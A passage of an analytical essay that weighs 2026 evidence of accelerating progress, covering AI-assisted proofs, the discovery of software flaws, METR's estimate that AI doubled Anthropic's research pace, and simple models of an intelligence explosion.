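The results of autumn 2026 covered a wider range than three board games. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The first computer-checkable version was 17.4 million lines long, and Claude later helped cut it to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*.

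On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem means that some algebraic formulas are short to define but need an enormous number of additions and multiplications to compute. The next day OpenAI released a new method for linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution under constraints such as limited money or materials. Its number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have, a goal that Sophie Huiberts (2026) counts among the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

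On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. The results included a new attack, though The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) explains that the codes now in use are safe from it. Meanwhile, people using general-purpose AI models had been solving dozens of historical ciphers, according to AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026).

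The first four of these results probably count as one piece of evidence, because they came from two companies' models and all needed long mathematical arguments. A computer can check each step in much of this work, so developers can train models on such problems and a model can discard failed attempts. The ciphers need different knowledge, such as old languages and spelling, but they are also easy to check, because a wrong solution usually produces gibberish. The dates are not independent either, since two companies released proofs of the same theorem on the same day, which suggests that competition affected when the results appeared.

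Rapid progress in finding software security flaws has partly separate causes from progress on other fronts. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a sharp rise in reported flaws. OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 reported flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI found at least 18 of those, but people were also spending far more on the search. Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million of access to Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws. Some of the rise may matter less than it appears. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%, although exploitation often comes months or years later.

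The two accelerations within AI, in reasoning models from 2024 and in OpenAI's pretraining loss from 2026, seem more independent. Together they are better evidence of a general speed-up than a second famous theorem would be.

### Where progress didn't speed up

The acceleration is less general than it seems from the fields with breakthroughs alone. METR's August study also followed seven measures of how efficiently computers solve particular problems, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. One measure tracked Stockfish, whose successive versions, tested on the same hardware, gained about 50 Elo points a year from 2013 to 2026, with no sign of speeding up. Another tracked Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems. Its yearly releases from 2022 to 2025 ran 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster.

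Progress on the theory of multiplying large matrices had almost stopped. The time needed grows as a power of the matrix size. Between 1969 and 1990, mathematicians lowered the best proved exponent from 2.807 to 2.376, but six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024.

METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported that AI could improve the best known solution to every optimisation problem they tried. It suggested that people may spend less on these problems, language models may be less suited to them, or companies may keep their improvements secret. The study also came before the autumn results. November's linear programming method is a major advance in optimisation, but a better theoretical limit on the number of steps doesn't necessarily make a program like Gurobi faster.

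Science as a whole had changed less than the headlines suggested, at least by mid-2026. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper in a large online archive. Authors were each publishing more papers, but mostly because papers had more coauthors. In mathematics, monthly combinatorics submissions roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but METR warned that this doesn't mean discoveries doubled.

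Physical technologies are a better test of the first meaning of singularity, since many of them improve for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) proposes measuring each year's progress in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft by how many years it would have taken at the pace of the past two decades. Nobody publishes that figure, but clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air both fell well short of what forecasters expected in 2022, while AI progress exceeded expectations.

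So accelerating change is a fair description of AI, mathematics and the search for software flaws, but not yet of technology in general, and von Neumann and Ulam were talking about the whole of human affairs.

### Have forecasts stopped working?

Vinge's limit to prediction comes after superhuman intelligence, so we can't use today's forecasting errors to judge whether he was right, only whether forecasts are already getting worse. Forecasters who underestimated AI because they didn't trust the faster trend made an ordinary, correctable mistake. If we were near a real limit to prediction, extending the latest trend should work no better than guessing, but it has often worked quite well for benchmark scores and time horizons.

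Forecasts of when famous mathematical problems would be solved were off by decades, but forecasters never had a trend to extrapolate for those problems, so these errors don't show that prediction has become harder.

Cryptography is a more troubling case. In early December 2026, US government agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to codes that resist quantum computers, after new discoveries about the cryptography now in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, takes this as a warning that AI will gain abilities nobody has considered, including some that will seem obvious afterwards. Yet cryptographers had already spent years designing the replacement codes because of a different danger, quantum computers, so preparation can be useful even when people are wrong about what they are preparing for.

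A more capable mind may also be unpredictable in some ways and predictable in others. Before AlphaGo played Ke Jie in 2017, no Go player could have said what moves it would make, because anyone who could would have been as strong as AlphaGo. But most players correctly predicted that it would win. Vinge's argument applies best to predicting the moves. For a superhuman AI in the real world, predicting even the outcome depends on knowing what the AI is trying to do.

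### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Good's explosion needs a loop in which better AI does better research on AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the full version recursive self-improvement, in which a system can design and develop its own successor without human help, and adds, "We are not there yet." A weaker form of the loop, in which AI does much of the work but people are still in charge, may already exist.

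The best evidence is METR's estimate, made after an 11-week study of Anthropic between August and October 2026, that the company's pace of progress had doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the doubling. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, although other causes were probably more important in late 2025. Depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

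The result surprised people who follow AI progress closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

If progress really has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the doubling. AI improves through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each used to supply half of all progress and compute still grows as before, algorithms must now improve three times as fast:

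0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple economic model that weights labour and experiments equally, progress on algorithms rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates that AI makes researchers four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

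Reports of how much AI speeds up work can mislead. In a METR (2026) survey, participants said that AI tools made them about three times as fast, but that their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. Counting code can mislead too. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI, but Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that this implies they were only a little over twice as productive.

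A direct test in July 2026 produced much less dramatic results. METR had AI agents work alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human participants need roughly 16 hours, worth about $2,400, to cut the training time by 1%. The agents were better value than people only up to a budget of between zero and $3,000, and METR called the overall gains "still modest". Both findings could be right, because Anthropic's researchers work alongside AI and use stronger models than METR tested.

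### Would the loop keep going?

A speed-up isn't the same as an explosion. A simple model shows what an explosion would take. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and E the total research effort so far, with A proportional to E^r. A larger r means that extra effort brings larger improvements. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort builds up at a rate proportional to A, so

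dE/dt = cE^r

When r = 1, growth is exponential. When r is greater than 1, effort reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the hyperbola. When r = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before, so growth keeps slowing. The example in which infinitely many doublings took 36 months corresponds to an r of about 1.18.

If experiments matter as much as labour and the laboratory can't run more of them, r has to exceed 2 instead of 1. Better algorithms could reduce the resources each experiment needs and lower that threshold again. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises a further difficulty, which is that some of the best ideas, including the transformer, show their benefit only in large models. Automated researchers who can run only small experiments might never find them.

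METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong that conclusion is.

On 27 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagreed mainly about the chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Kokotajlo thinks companies will probably automate AI research fully in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do will then disappear quickly.

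Erdil agrees that AI is advancing fast. He expects that within a year, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040. But he doubts that AI could keep improving its own software many times over, with the same chips and roughly the same data, until it made about ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence so far is too weak to make that likely.

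That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence. METR measured one doubling of pace, at one company, over about a year, while an explosion needs the loop to keep working through many more doublings. Hyperbolic growth in ships and population looked just as convincing until it stopped. But Erdil's 20% is hardly reassuring, and both men agreed that their estimates don't differ hugely. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 50% and score the forecasts in bits, as Christiano did for the Olympiad, Kokotajlo would gain 1.3 bits over Erdil if an explosion happened before 2029, and Erdil would gain 0.7 over Kokotajlo if it didn't.

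Useful evidence may come sooner. Cotra points out that AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new speed, because ideas keep getting harder to find. A fixed tenfold boost would raise the pace for a while and then wear off. If Anthropic's pace is still double the old one at the end of 2027, without faster growth in compute or staff, the help from AI must have kept growing. If the pace has doubled again, Good's intelligence explosion will be much harder to dismiss.
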